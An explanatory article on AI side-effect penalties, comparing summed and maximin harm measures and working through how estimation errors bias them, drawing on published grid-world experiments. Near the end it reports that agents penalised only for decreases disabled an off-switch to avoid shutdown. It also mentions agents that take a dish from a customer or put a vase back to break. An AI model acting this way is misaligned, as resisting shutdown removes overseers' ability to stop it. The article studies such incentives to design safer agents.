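# Estimation error in AI side-effect penalties: maximin against summed harm

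## The two penalties and the errors that enter them

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an AI agent causes while carrying out a task that did not require it, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room. Designers cannot list every harmful side effect in advance, so one general remedy is to lower the agent's reward whenever its actions leave other people worse off. The agent can only estimate how much each person loses, and the designer must choose whether to base the penalty on the sum of these estimates or on the largest one. Estimation errors affect the two penalties differently, so the choice between them is partly statistical.

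*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot chef that works in the shared kitchen of a university dormitory. The students who use the kitchen next need a clean worktop and perhaps some of the milk, and a student with a severe allergy needs the kitchen to be free of the allergen. These students are bystanders, meaning people or other agents whose interests the robot's actions may affect but whose goals are not part of its task.

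### Reward, weight and baseline

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. A value function gives the total reward that someone can expect from each state of the world onwards, usually with later rewards discounted. A student's value function would give a high number to a clean, stocked kitchen and a low number to one with peanut dust on the worktop.

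Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, a paper from the AI company DeepMind, write the agent's total reward at each step as

task reward − β × penalty

where the penalty measures how far the world has moved from a comparison state, and β is a weight that the designer sets. The weight has to separate two kinds of damage. An agent in a hurry gains little by walking through a vase instead of around it, so the penalty should outweigh that gain. An agent with orders to make an omelette has to break eggs, and there the task reward should win.

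*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the effect of the weight with a small experiment. Two agents share a simulated workshop with a single key, and each agent loses one point for every step it takes. Leaving with the key saved the first agent one point and lost the other agent 90, so the first agent did this when its weight on the other agent's reward was below 1/90, or about 0.011. With a weight between 1/90 and 1, it returned the key on its way out, and with a weight above 1, it let the other agent work first.

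The baseline, the state used for comparison, must be chosen as carefully as the weight. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent is also penalised for changes it did not cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, Krakovna and colleagues found that such an agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. Comparing instead with a world in which the agent never acted removes this fault but introduces another. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. Krakovna and colleagues therefore favour a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing at that one step. The agent is then penalised once for each change and receives no penalty for doing nothing. Because a vase that the agent has just set on a moving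 belt is still whole, Krakovna and colleagues account for delayed harm by running both states forward with the agent idle and comparing what happens.

### Summed, mean and maximin penalties

Write Vᵢ(b) for the expected future value of bystander i under the baseline and Vᵢ(a) for the same bystander's value after action a. The bystander's loss is

Lᵢ(a) = Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(a)

and a negative loss is a gain. With n bystanders, the summed penalty is L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ, the mean penalty is that total divided by n, and the maximin penalty is the largest single loss, max(L₁, …, Lₙ).

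Suppose that the robot chef has cooked with peanuts and that three students, the last of them allergic, will use the kitchen next. The robot can wipe the worktop, or it can disinfect the whole room, which keeps everyone out for an hour. With invented numbers for the losses:

| Action | Student A | Student B | Student C (allergic) | Sum | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the worktop | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
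| Disinfect the room | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

A robot with the summed penalty wipes the worktop, and a robot with the maximin penalty disinfects the room. When the number of bystanders, n, is fixed, the mean penalty ranks actions as the sum does, and a mean penalty with weight nβ equals a summed penalty with weight β. The maximin penalty ignores how many people are harmed, so disinfecting would still score 3 if only one of the three students lost anything by it.

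The name "maximin" comes from welfare economics, where a maximin rule selects the option that makes the minimum welfare as high as possible. Here the rule applies to the change in welfare that the agent causes, which for bystander i is −Lᵢ. The smallest of −L₁, …, −Lₙ is the negative of the largest loss, so maximizing the smallest change is the same as minimizing the largest loss. The philosopher John Rawls is the usual reference for maximin, but the Rawlsian rule applies to levels of welfare, not changes in it. A student who was already badly off may remain the worst-off person in the building even though the robot caused her no loss. The two versions agree whenever all bystanders have the same value under the baseline, but otherwise they can protect different people.

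Many penalties also use clipping, which replaces each loss by max(Lᵢ, 0), so that a gain counts as zero and cannot offset someone else's loss. Clipping also removes negative errors that would otherwise offset positive ones. Krakovna and colleagues treat clipping as one setting of a general formula, a weighted sum of differences in value that can count only decreases or every change. The values in their own penalty measure how easily the agent can still reach each state of the world, rather than how well off any bystander is.

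### Four ways to count other people's value

A group at the University of Toronto replaced the agent's own abilities with the interests of others. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, start from a finite list of possible value functions V, each with a probability P(V). An entry in the list may stand for a different person, or for a different guess about the same person. The agent works alone until it reaches a final state s′, and the others act only afterwards. At each step it receives its task reward times a coefficient α₁. At the last step it also receives γ·α₂·F, where γ is the discount factor, α₂ is the weight on other people's interests, and F is one of the following, with s₀ as the starting state:

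- expected future return: Σ P(V)·V(s′)
- worst-case future return: the minimum of V(s′) over every V with P(V) > 0
- the clipped version: Σ P(V)·min(V(s′), V(s₀))

They mention a further rule in words, the expected return of whoever would be worst off. The 2021 preprint spells it out. Each individual i has a separate list of possible value functions Vᵢⱼ with probabilities P(Vᵢⱼ), and the agent receives, in place of α₂·F,

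minᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′)

where αᵢ is the weight on individual i. The 2024 restatement adds that a designer could instead use generalized Gini weights, which grow as a person's expected return falls.

Two of these rules are equivalent to penalties. The expected return equals a constant minus the mean loss, because the values in the starting state do not depend on what the agent does. Similarly, min(V(s′), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) minus the clipped loss, so the clipped version in effect penalizes the mean clipped loss, with the starting state as baseline. The two minimum rules do not convert to penalties as directly, because they compare levels of value rather than losses.

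The worst-off rule multiplies each person's value by a weight αᵢ before taking the minimum, so the effect of a weight depends on whether the values are positive or negative. In the Toronto experiments every step costs a point, so values tend to be negative and a larger αᵢ makes individual i more likely to determine the result. With positive values the effect reverses. If one person has value 8 and weight 2, and another has value 10 and weight 1, their weighted values are 16 and 10, so the agent attends to the second person, who is better off and has the smaller weight.

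The two minimum rules also respond differently to uncertainty. Suppose two students have equal weights of 1, and the kitchen is worth 5 to student A for certain after the robot has finished. It is worth 8 to student B if she has no allergy and −50 if she has one, and the probability that she has one is 1 per cent. The worst-case rule gives −50. Under the worst-off rule, student B's expected value is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 50 = 7.42, so the result is student A's lower value of 5. If the probability of an allergy is 10 per cent, student B's expected value falls to 2.2, and that becomes the result. The worst-case rule still gives −50, as it does for any probability above zero, however small. At exactly zero, it gives 5.

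The worst-case rule ignores how probable a bad possibility is and counts it only if someone has listed it. Alamdari and colleagues suggest the rule for avoiding rare disasters, where ignoring probability may be an advantage. But the less sure the designer is of what a student wants, the longer the list grows, and adding possibilities can lower the minimum but never raise it. The worst-off rule averages over the possibilities for each person before it compares people. The maximin penalty similarly uses one estimate per bystander and then compares bystanders.

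### The doll example

In the Toronto group's clearest illustration, six agents enter a grid world one after another, each from its own entry point. Each agent wants to play with a doll, leave it somewhere for the next agent and exit where it entered, and it loses one point per step. Only Agent 1 learns. In the conference paper, Alamdari and colleagues set α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, and their list of value functions contains each agent's optimal value function, all with equal probability.

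Under the expected-return rule, agent 1's best policy is to leave the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents. Under the worst-case rule, it places the doll to minimize its distance from the furthest agent. Under the clipped rule, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm agent 6. Two comparison agents left the others worse off. One accounted only for its own future interests and left the doll at its own entry point, and the other had no extra reward and carried the doll away. A workshop version of the study, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, reports the same placements with α₂ = 5, so the result does not depend on one setting of the weight.

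Each agent in this example has exactly one value function, so the worst case over value functions is also the worst-off individual, and the two minimum rules give the same result. The maximin penalty, which is based on losses, would lead to the same choice as the clipped rule here. Leaving the doll alone harms nobody and scores zero under both. Any move that harms agent 6 has a largest loss at least as great as its mean clipped loss, so at the same weight the maximin penalty makes moving the doll no more attractive than the clipped rule does.

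The example has no statistical uncertainty. The environments are deterministic, and the group trained the other agents beforehand (for 900,000 steps in the preprint's version of the doll world), then gave their value functions to agent 1. The placements therefore show what each rule does with correct inputs.

### Where errors come from

A robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate the students' value functions, and one source of error is having too few observations. If the robot estimates a student's loss by averaging m independent observations, each with standard deviation s around the true value, the standard deviation of the average is s/√m. Four observations therefore halve the error of a single one, and halving it again takes sixteen in total. The robot would have very few observations of a guest who cooks there once, so its estimate of that guest's loss would be less precise.

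Error from a wrong model is harder to remove, because more data of the same kind may not correct it. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) say that any model of a complex real setting, whether handmade or learned, will inevitably leave something out, so an agent's actions may have consequences it did not expect. They repeat the point in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022).

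The kitchen simulations of Alamdari and colleagues include an example of this. Cooking contaminates the room, and the next agent has an allergy. Cleaning the room takes one step and disinfecting it takes two. An agent that assumed the next cook would be like itself only cleaned the room, so the allergic agent could not cook. An agent with the allergic agent's true value function disinfected the room, and the next agent lost nothing. In a companion scenario, a tall agent that made the same assumption put the salt on the top shelf, so its shorter successor needed an extra step.

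Learned value functions bring errors of their own. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, observe that in practice it is difficult to obtain other people's rewards and value estimates. Their agent makes do with a substitute. It invents N random reward functions and learns from its own experience a function Qᵢ for each, where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s. Its side-effect penalty is

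(1/N) Σ |min(0, Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅))|

with ∅ for doing nothing. This is a clipped mean penalty with the stepwise inaction baseline, except that i counts invented reward functions and not people. To judge how another agent fares, the same functions are evaluated at that agent's position. Tong and colleagues justify this by the fact that both agents share an environment, which is reasonable in a small grid world, but any fault in the functions then enters every judgement about others. Their learning rule also never lowers an estimate: it keeps the old value or a higher new one. In an environment with chance in it, one lucky outcome would stay in the estimate for good.

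In the preprint, Alamdari and colleagues say they have not attempted to address how to acquire, represent or compute with a realistic distribution over value functions. They assume that one could come from watching the environment, from simulation or from crowdsourcing, and they concede that if it is wrong, designers may believe a policy sustains wellbeing when it does not. The workshop version adds that an agent might cause further side effects in a misguided effort to help. They also note that different agents may gain rewards on very different scales. This matters a good deal when the penalty takes a maximum, because a student whose values run into the hundreds will almost always have the largest loss.

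### The error model

For the calculations it is enough to write

estimated loss = true loss + error, or Xᵢ = Lᵢ + εᵢ

for each of the n bystanders. A positive error overstates the harm and a negative error understates it. Unless stated otherwise, the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the same for everyone. The zero mean is an assumption, and a generous one: a robot that knows nothing of allergies makes errors that all lean towards too little harm.

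A loss is the baseline value minus the value after the action, so its error is the difference between the errors in those two values. If the robot overrates the kitchen by the same amount in both states, the errors cancel. If the two errors are independent, each with standard deviation τ, the loss's error has standard deviation σ = τ√2, so the loss is harder to estimate than either value alone. Under the stepwise baseline, the two states are the same when the robot does nothing, so the estimated loss is zero and has no error.

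Errors for different bystanders may also be linked. They are independent if the error for one student carries no information about the error for another, as when the robot misjudges each student's habits separately. If all bystanders share a common error c, the error for bystander i is εᵢ = c + uᵢ, where the uᵢ are independent. For example, if a faulty allergen sensor makes the whole kitchen look cleaner than it is, c is negative and the robot underestimates the harm to all the students.

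## Why the largest of many noisy losses is overstated

In the error model above, the maximin penalty is too high on average, even though each estimated loss is correct on average. This is because the largest of several estimates tends to be one with a positive error.

Suppose the robot chef harms neither of two students, so both true losses are 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. The two errors are then equally likely to be (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1) or (−1, −1). The larger estimate is +1 in the first three cases and −1 in the last, so it averages 0.5. The penalty therefore overstates the largest loss by 0.5 on average.

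### The proof

Let bystander k be the one with the largest true loss, Lₖ.

1. The largest estimate is always at least as large as Xₖ, because Xₖ is one of the estimates.
2. The average of the largest estimate is therefore at least the average of Xₖ.
3. The error in Xₖ has mean zero, so the average of Xₖ is Lₖ, the largest true loss.

In symbols,

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(L₁, …, Lₙ)

where E stands for the average over the errors. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) contains a proof along these lines, because Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, repeatedly takes the largest of several noisy value estimates. The result is a case of Jensen's inequality. A convex function is one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and for such a function f the average of f(X) is at least f of the average of X. The maximum is convex. The errors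 need not be normal or independent for any of this, as long as their means are zero.

*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the bias is zero only if the bystander with the largest true loss is certain to have the largest estimate as well. If several bystanders tie for the largest loss, this must hold for each of them. Independent normal errors always leave some chance that another bystander's estimate is higher, so the bias is always above zero under the model used here.

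The same proof with the signs reversed shows that the smallest of several unbiased estimates is too low on average. The two minimum rules of Alamdari and colleagues use levels of value, so with noisy inputs they tend to understate how well the person or possibility with the lowest value does.

The proof compares the estimate with the largest *expected* loss. A designer could instead care about the average of the largest *actual* loss, where who suffers most varies by chance. That average can also exceed the largest expected loss, but the difference is then real and not an estimation error. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (Bachoc, Colomboni and Kaufmann, 2026) studies a target of this second kind. A platform posts prices to pairs of sellers and buyers, and in the Rawlsian version each trade's score is the smaller of the two traders' gains, averaged over trades. The paper's estimator also has a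 small bias, but it comes from combining observations at neighbouring prices, so it can't be used to judge the bias of a maximin penalty.

### When the action harms no one

If every true loss is zero, the estimates are only errors, and the whole penalty is spurious harm. The table gives the average penalty for independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, next to two approximations.

| Bystanders (n) | Average largest estimate | σ√(2 ln n) | Excess of σ√(2 ln n) | Quantile approximation |
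|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.48σ | 75% | 0.89σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.15σ | 39% | 1.59σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ | 3.03σ | 21% | 2.54σ |
| 1,000 | 3.24σ | 3.72σ | 15% | 3.26σ |

Suppose σ is 2 points on the scale of the kitchen example, where the allergic student lost 6 points if the robot only wiped the worktop. The largest estimated loss among 3 unharmed students averages 1.7 points. Among 100 it averages 5 points, and among 1,000 it averages 6.5, which is more than the allergic student's true loss.

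There is no simple exact formula for these averages, and people often use σ√(2 ln n) instead. It is an upper bound, and Jensen's inequality gives a short proof. For any positive number t,

e^(t·E[max]) ≤ E[e^(t·max)] ≤ n·e^(t²σ²/2)

The second step holds because, for any t > 0, e^(t·max) is at most the sum of e^(t·error) over all n errors. When the errors are normal, each term in that sum averages e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[max] ≤ (ln n)/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln n).

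The bound correctly shows that the bias grows slowly with n, but it is a poor estimate of the bias's size. According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page with exact values for up to 200 draws, the bound is very inaccurate in small samples. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, found that it is still about 6 per cent too high for a billion draws, and they recommend dropping it unless n is "fantastically large". They suggest using the value that a normal variable exceeds with probability e^(−γ)/n, or about 0.5615/n, where γ is Euler's constant. The last column of the table shows this approximation. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a formula simple enough for a pocket calculator, σ(0.2069 ln(ln n)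 + 0.942)⁴, for n from 2 to 100 million. For 1,000 bystanders it gives 3.24σ, which matches the exact value to two decimals.

The bias is proportional to σ and grows only slowly with n, so more data can make up for a large number of bystanders. Going from 10 to 500 bystanders roughly doubles the bias, from 1.54σ to 3.04σ. Four times as many observations of each bystander would halve σ and return the bias to about its original size.

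Clipping, which replaces negative results with zero, has little effect on these figures. The largest of n independent errors is negative only if all of them are, which has probability 1/2ⁿ, or one in eight for 3 bystanders and about one in a thousand for 10. Clipping raises the average for 3 bystanders from 0.85σ to 0.89σ and leaves the others unchanged to two decimals.

An error common to all the estimates shifts the largest by the same amount as the rest and averages out to zero over many cases, so only the independent parts of the errors produce the bias. If half the variance of each error is common to all bystanders, the independent part has a standard deviation of 0.71σ, and the bias for 100 unharmed bystanders falls from 2.51σ to 1.77σ. The common error remains in the penalty and may be large in any single case.

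Errors that are not normally distributed can produce a larger bias. Van Hasselt cites a general upper limit on this bias, which is σ√(n − 1) for n errors with the same standard deviation σ, or nearly 10σ for 100 bystanders. That is about four times the figure for normally distributed errors, so a few rare but very large errors could matter more than the table suggests.

We can check the table against one of van Hasselt's simulations, in which the errors are only approximately normal. He simulated 100,000 visitors to a website, divided equally among 1,000 advertisements, and gave each visitor a one-half chance of clicking, whichever advertisement they saw. With 100 visitors per advertisement, each measured click rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so by the table, the highest measured rate should exceed the true rate by 3.24 × 5, or about 16 points. In the simulation, it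 was more than 15 points too high.

### When one loss stands out

The bias is largest when all the true losses are equal, as they are when no one suffers a loss. If L* is the largest true loss, each estimate is at most L* plus its error, so the largest estimate is at most L* plus the largest error. The bias is therefore at most the average of the largest error, which is the figure in the table. When the true losses are equal, the bias reaches that figure whatever their size. For example, an action that causes each of 100 people a loss of 6 points receives an average penalty of 6 + 2.51σ.

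The bias is smaller when one bystander loses much more than the others. For two bystanders there is an exact formula. If their true losses differ by d, the bias is

θ·φ(d/θ) − d·Φ(−d/θ), with θ = σ√2

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The next table gives the results for a harmed bystander whose loss is d and who is accompanied by either 1 or 99 unharmed bystanders. The column for 99 comes from a numerical approximation under the same model.

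| True loss of the harmed bystander (d) | Bias with 1 unharmed bystander | Bias with 99 unharmed bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56σ | 2.51σ |
| 1σ | 0.20σ | 1.54σ |
| 2σ | 0.05σ | 0.73σ |
| 3σ | 0.01σ | 0.23σ |
| 4σ | below 0.01σ | 0.04σ |
| 5σ | below 0.01σ | below 0.01σ |

When an action harms one person and there is only one other, the bias is negligible if the loss is 2σ. With 99 others, the loss must be about 4σ, because the largest of their 99 errors averages about 2.5σ and the harmed person's estimate must be well above that. The maximin penalty is therefore close to correct on average when one person faces a severe and obvious loss. It is least accurate when an action harms everyone about equally or harms nobody, and most everyday actions of a kitchen robot probably harm nobody.

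van Hasselt found the same dependence in a more realistic version of the advertising simulation, with 300,000 visitors and true click rates spread evenly between 2 and 5 per cent. With 30 advertisements, the highest measured rate was the most accurate of the estimators he compared. With 3,000, it was the least accurate. The larger number leaves only 100 visitors for each advertisement instead of 10,000, and it also packs the true rates much closer together, so that many advertisements compete for first place.

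### Whether an unbiased estimator exists

With 100 bystanders, the bias can be anywhere from zero to 2.51σ, depending on the gaps between the true losses. The agent does not know these gaps, so the designer cannot correct the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. Subtracting the full 2.51σ would remove the spurious harm when the action harms nobody, but it would understate a loss that is well above the others, which is the loss the maximin penalty is meant to catch.

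No formula can estimate the largest loss without bias in every case. Van Hasselt reports that Blumenthal and Cohen proved in 1968 that the larger of two normal means has no unbiased estimator, and that Dhariyal and colleagues extended the proof in 1985 to any number of means and to other distributions. An example with two bystanders shows why. If the second bystander's true loss is zero and the first's rises from below zero to above it, the larger true loss stays at zero until the first loss passes zero, and then rises with it. Its graph therefore has a sharp corner. The average result of any reasonable estimator changes smoothly as the first loss changes, because random errors blur the corner. A smooth curve cannot match a line with a corner everywhere, so the estimator must be wrong on average for at least some values of the first loss.

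Hirano and Porter (2012), in *Impossibility Results for Nondifferentiable Functionals*, proved a more general version. If the quantity of interest has such corners, no sequence of estimators becomes locally unbiased as the sample grows. More observations shrink both σ and the bias, but near a tie, the bias in units of σ cannot disappear for every set of losses.

The same problem occurs in economics, where researchers often know only that a quantity lies below each of several estimated limits. They then take the lowest limit, which is too low on average, so the range of possible values looks narrower than it is. Because an unbiased estimate is impossible, Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, aim for an upper limit that is at or above the true one at least half the time in large samples. For the same reason, the machine-learning paper *Estimating Maximum Expected Value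 Through Gaussian Approximation* replaces the largest estimate with a weighted average of all the estimates.

Another alternative is to divide the observations, using one part to find the bystander with the largest estimated loss and the other to estimate that bystander's loss. The noise that influenced the choice then doesn't bias the second estimate. van Hasselt proved that this method, a form of cross-validation, never overestimates the largest loss on average, and that it underestimates it on average whenever it might pick a bystander whose true loss is not the largest. For a penalty on harm, underestimating may well be more dangerous than overestimating.

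*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines measures of whether a machine-learning model performs equally well for different groups of people. Common measures are the gap between the best and worst group, the ratio between them, and the largest distance of any group from the average. In simulations with 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups, all of these measures were too high on average, even when the model served every group equally well. The variance between groups was also too high, but the excess is the average of the groups' squared standard errors, which can be subtracted. The measures based on a maximum or minimum have no comparably simple correction.

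### When some estimates are noisier than others

So far every bystander has had the same σ, and each of 100 unharmed bystanders has had a 1 in 100 chance of receiving the largest estimate. Now suppose the robot has watched 99 of them cook nine times each, but has watched the last, a guest, only once. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the guest's error has a standard deviation of 3σ if the others' errors have a standard deviation of σ.

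The largest of the other 99 estimates averages about 2.5σ and varies little (its standard deviation is about 0.43σ). The guest's estimate exceeds it if the guest's error is more than roughly 2.5σ, which is only 0.83 of the guest's own standard deviation. Because the error is normally distributed, this happens about 20 per cent of the time, and the guest then appears to be the person worst harmed, although the robot has harmed nobody. In those cases, the guest's estimated loss averages about 4.1σ. The average penalty over all cases rises from 2.51σ to 2.85σ.

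This distortion depends on the number of bystanders. If the error in one person's estimated loss has a standard deviation of 3σ and the errors for two others have σ, that person comes out worst 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all three had the same standard deviation. In a group of 1,000, the figures are about 14 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The chance is lower in the larger group, but it is about 140 times what it would be with equal standard deviations.

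A noisy estimate can also cause a maximin penalty to leave out the person who is actually harmed. Suppose a student whom the robot knows well loses 3σ, and the robot estimates this loss with an error of σ. The guest loses nothing, but the robot's estimate of the guest's loss has an error of 3σ. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of σ√10, or 3.16σ, so the guest's estimated loss is higher than the student's about 17 per cent of the time. The maximin penalty would then depend only on the guest's imaginary loss.

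Lum and colleagues studied how noisy estimates inflate the differences between groups rather than which group comes out worst, but their data show how easily unequal noise arises. They trained a model to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared its performance across 8 age groups and 5 racial groups. The largest age group made up 27 per cent of the test data and the smallest 0.1 per cent. One measure was the share of high earners that the model identified correctly. Without a correction for noise, the analysis indicated with high confidence that this share differed between age groups and between racial groups, but after the correction the data were consistent with no difference.

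Lum and colleagues warn that handling this noise by leaving out people with too little data may further marginalize those who are already marginalized. Excluding them would also be a bad rule for the kitchen, because the guest the robot has seen only once may be the one with the allergy. Shrinkage, discussed later, keeps that guest in the calculation but gives the noisy estimate less influence.

### Adding possibilities to a worst-case rule

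The worst-case rule of Alamdari and colleagues takes the minimum over a list of possible value functions, so the length of the list has the same role as the number of bystanders in the maximin penalty. Adding a value function can lower the minimum but never raise it, so the estimated harm can only rise or stay the same. Because the rule does not average over the list, even a very improbable value function can increase the estimate.

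Even a list of sensible guesses has this effect. Suppose the designer describes each of three students by 10 guesses at the kitchen's value to that student, and the guesses are independent and normally distributed around the true value with standard deviation σ. If the true value is the same for all three students, the minimum of one guess per student is too low by 0.85σ on average, and the minimum of all 30 guesses is too low by 2.04σ. Each added guess is less likely than the last to lower the minimum (the 101st has a 1 in 101 chance), but the expected minimum keeps falling. A designer who describes the same uncertainty with more guesses therefore gets a more pessimistic result without having learned anything about the students.

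Observations may not bring the estimate back up either. If the robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, it can eliminate a possibility only by observing something that would be impossible if that possibility were true. With normally distributed observation errors, no observation is impossible. In the earlier example, the kitchen is worth −50 to student B if she has an allergy. The robot could watch her cook without trouble for a year, and the probability of an allergy would become tiny, but the worst-case value would still be −50.

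## When adding losses cancels the errors, and which harms it hides

The summed penalty avoids the upward bias of the maximum. For the two unharmed students in the earlier example, whose estimates are each wrong by +1 or −1, the sum is +2 in one case out of four, 0 in two and −2 in one, so it averages zero. The same is true for any number of bystanders, even if the errors are not independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

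A total that is correct on average can still be badly wrong in a single case. The more the individual errors cancel, the smaller the error in the total tends to be.

### The sum and the mean

The variance of a sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances. With n bystanders and an error of standard deviation σ for each, the error in the total has variance nσ² and standard deviation σ√n. Dividing by n gives the error of the mean, whose standard deviation is σ/√n. For 100 bystanders, the standard deviation is 10σ for the total and 0.1σ for the mean.

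The noise in the sum therefore grows with the number of bystanders, while the noise in the mean shrinks. Neither fact means much by itself, since dividing by n shrinks the true losses as much as the errors. What matters is the ratio of the true penalty to the standard deviation of its error, and this is the same for the sum and the mean. If k of the n bystanders each lose d and the others lose nothing, this signal-to-noise ratio is

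kd / (σ√n)

The estimate for a single harmed bystander has a ratio of d/σ. Adding up all the estimates improves on that only if k is greater than √n, which means more than 10 people harmed in a group of 100. If each harmed person loses 2σ, adding raises the ratio from 2 to 20 when all 100 are harmed, but lowers it to 0.2 when only one is.

Bystanders whom the action does not affect add noise to the sum but no signal. Geneticists have the same problem when they test whether rare variants of a gene influence a disease. A burden test combines the variants into a single score, and *RAREsim2*, a paper on simulating such data, warns that including variants with no effect can dilute the signal. If a kitchen robot knew for certain that only 4 of 100 residents ever enter the kitchen, it could leave out the other 96 and reduce the noise in its sum from 10σ to 2σ.

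Unequal weights also weaken the cancellation. In an example from Alamdari and colleagues, an AI agent and two people, Alice and Bob, are walking to an exit. Each loses a point per step, and Alice loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. The agent walks around the garden when Alice's interests have a weight of 1, but when they have a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which makes Bob take the longer way too. Suppose the agent had to estimate both people's losses with independent errors of standard deviation σ. The standard deviation would be 10σ for Alice's weighted error and σ√(10² + 1²), or 10.05σ, for the error in the total, so almost all of the noise would come from the estimate of Alice's loss. At that weight, an estimated loss to Alice of little more than 5 points would justify the fence.

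### Clipping keeps the positive errors

Clipping keeps gains from offsetting losses, but it also removes the negative errors that would cancel positive ones. If the action affects nobody, half of the errors are negative and become zero. The positive half average 0.80σ, so each bystander adds σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ, of spurious harm on average. Penalizing the absolute size of each change makes the negative errors positive and adds an average of 0.80σ per bystander.

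For 100 unharmed bystanders, the clipped sum averages 40σ and the sum of absolute differences averages 80σ, while the largest estimate averages only 2.5σ. If σ is 2 points, the clipped sum averages 80 points of harm, more than 13 times what the allergic student loses when the robot only wipes the worktop. The clipped sum's standard deviation is only 5.8σ, too small for the sum to fall to zero by chance.

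Averaging over more bystanders does not help with this, because the expected value of the clipped mean is 0.40σ for any number of bystanders. A larger group only makes the clipped mean vary less around 0.40σ.

Clipping is itself a maximum, because it takes the larger of an estimate and zero, so the proof of the maximin bias applies here too. For a bystander with a true loss or gain of size d, clipping adds

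σ·φ(d/σ) − d·Φ(−d/σ)

on average, where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and distribution function. Taking absolute values adds twice as much.

| Size of the true loss or gain | Added by clipping | Added by absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40σ | 0.80σ |
| 1σ | 0.08σ | 0.17σ |
| 2σ | 0.01σ | 0.02σ |
| 3σ | below 0.01σ | below 0.01σ |

Nearly all of the spurious harm comes from people whom the action hardly affects, and they usually make up most of a large group. Adding the same offset to every action's penalty would not change how the actions rank, but with the stepwise inaction baseline the penalty for doing nothing is exactly zero, so it gets no offset.

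The bias also depends on when the clipping happens. Clipping the total once, after adding up the losses, would add only 0.40σ√n, or 4σ for 100 bystanders, but gains could then offset losses again. The clipped rule of Alamdari and colleagues clips each value function in the list separately. If the list contains several guesses about one student, the rule penalizes uncertainty about her even when her expected loss is zero. Suppose moving the milk is equally likely to leave her 4 points better off or 4 points worse off. Clipping each guess gives a penalty of 2, whereas clipping her expected loss gives 0. A designer may want that extra caution, but the penalty is then no longer an estimate of her expected loss.

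Gains and losses within one value function still offset each other, so, as Alamdari and colleagues note, the best policy under the clipped rule might cause harm and do just enough good to make up for it.

### Which published penalties clip

The relative reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues is a clipped mean. For every state s of the world, it compares how easily the agent can reach s from the baseline state b and from its current state a:

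(1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(a; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and R lies between 0 and 1, with higher values for states within easier reach.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use absolute differences. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, often random ones, and penalizes any change in how well it could score on them:

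Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The penalty counts increases as well as decreases because an agent that avoids shutdown keeps its ability to collect rewards, so a penalty on decreases alone gives it no reason to accept being switched off. In one grid world, the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. The agent penalized only for decreases disabled the switch, while the agent penalized for absolute differences did not. Both versions behaved well in four other test environments.

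Krakovna and colleagues also tested both clipped and absolute penalties. In a similar off-switch environment with the inaction baseline, agents with clipped penalties disabled the switch and agents with absolute penalties did not. But absolute penalties did worse in the vase environment. With undiscounted reachability, which ignores how many steps it takes to reach a state, the clipped penalty didn't count taking the vase off the belt, because the agent could undo it. The absolute penalty did count it, so the agent put the vase back on the belt to break. They also caution that penalizing every difference can hinder desirable changes.

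Both groups compared the incentives that clipping and absolute values create, using small grid worlds where the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. Their results therefore show little about the drawbacks of either choice when the estimates are noisy.

Two later methods use the same operations. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, average absolute differences between values that neural networks have learned. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, reward the agent for staying able to complete possible future tasks. The agent gets this reward only when both it and an imaginary agent that starts from the baseline state have reached the goal. In a deterministic environment, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability with clipping.

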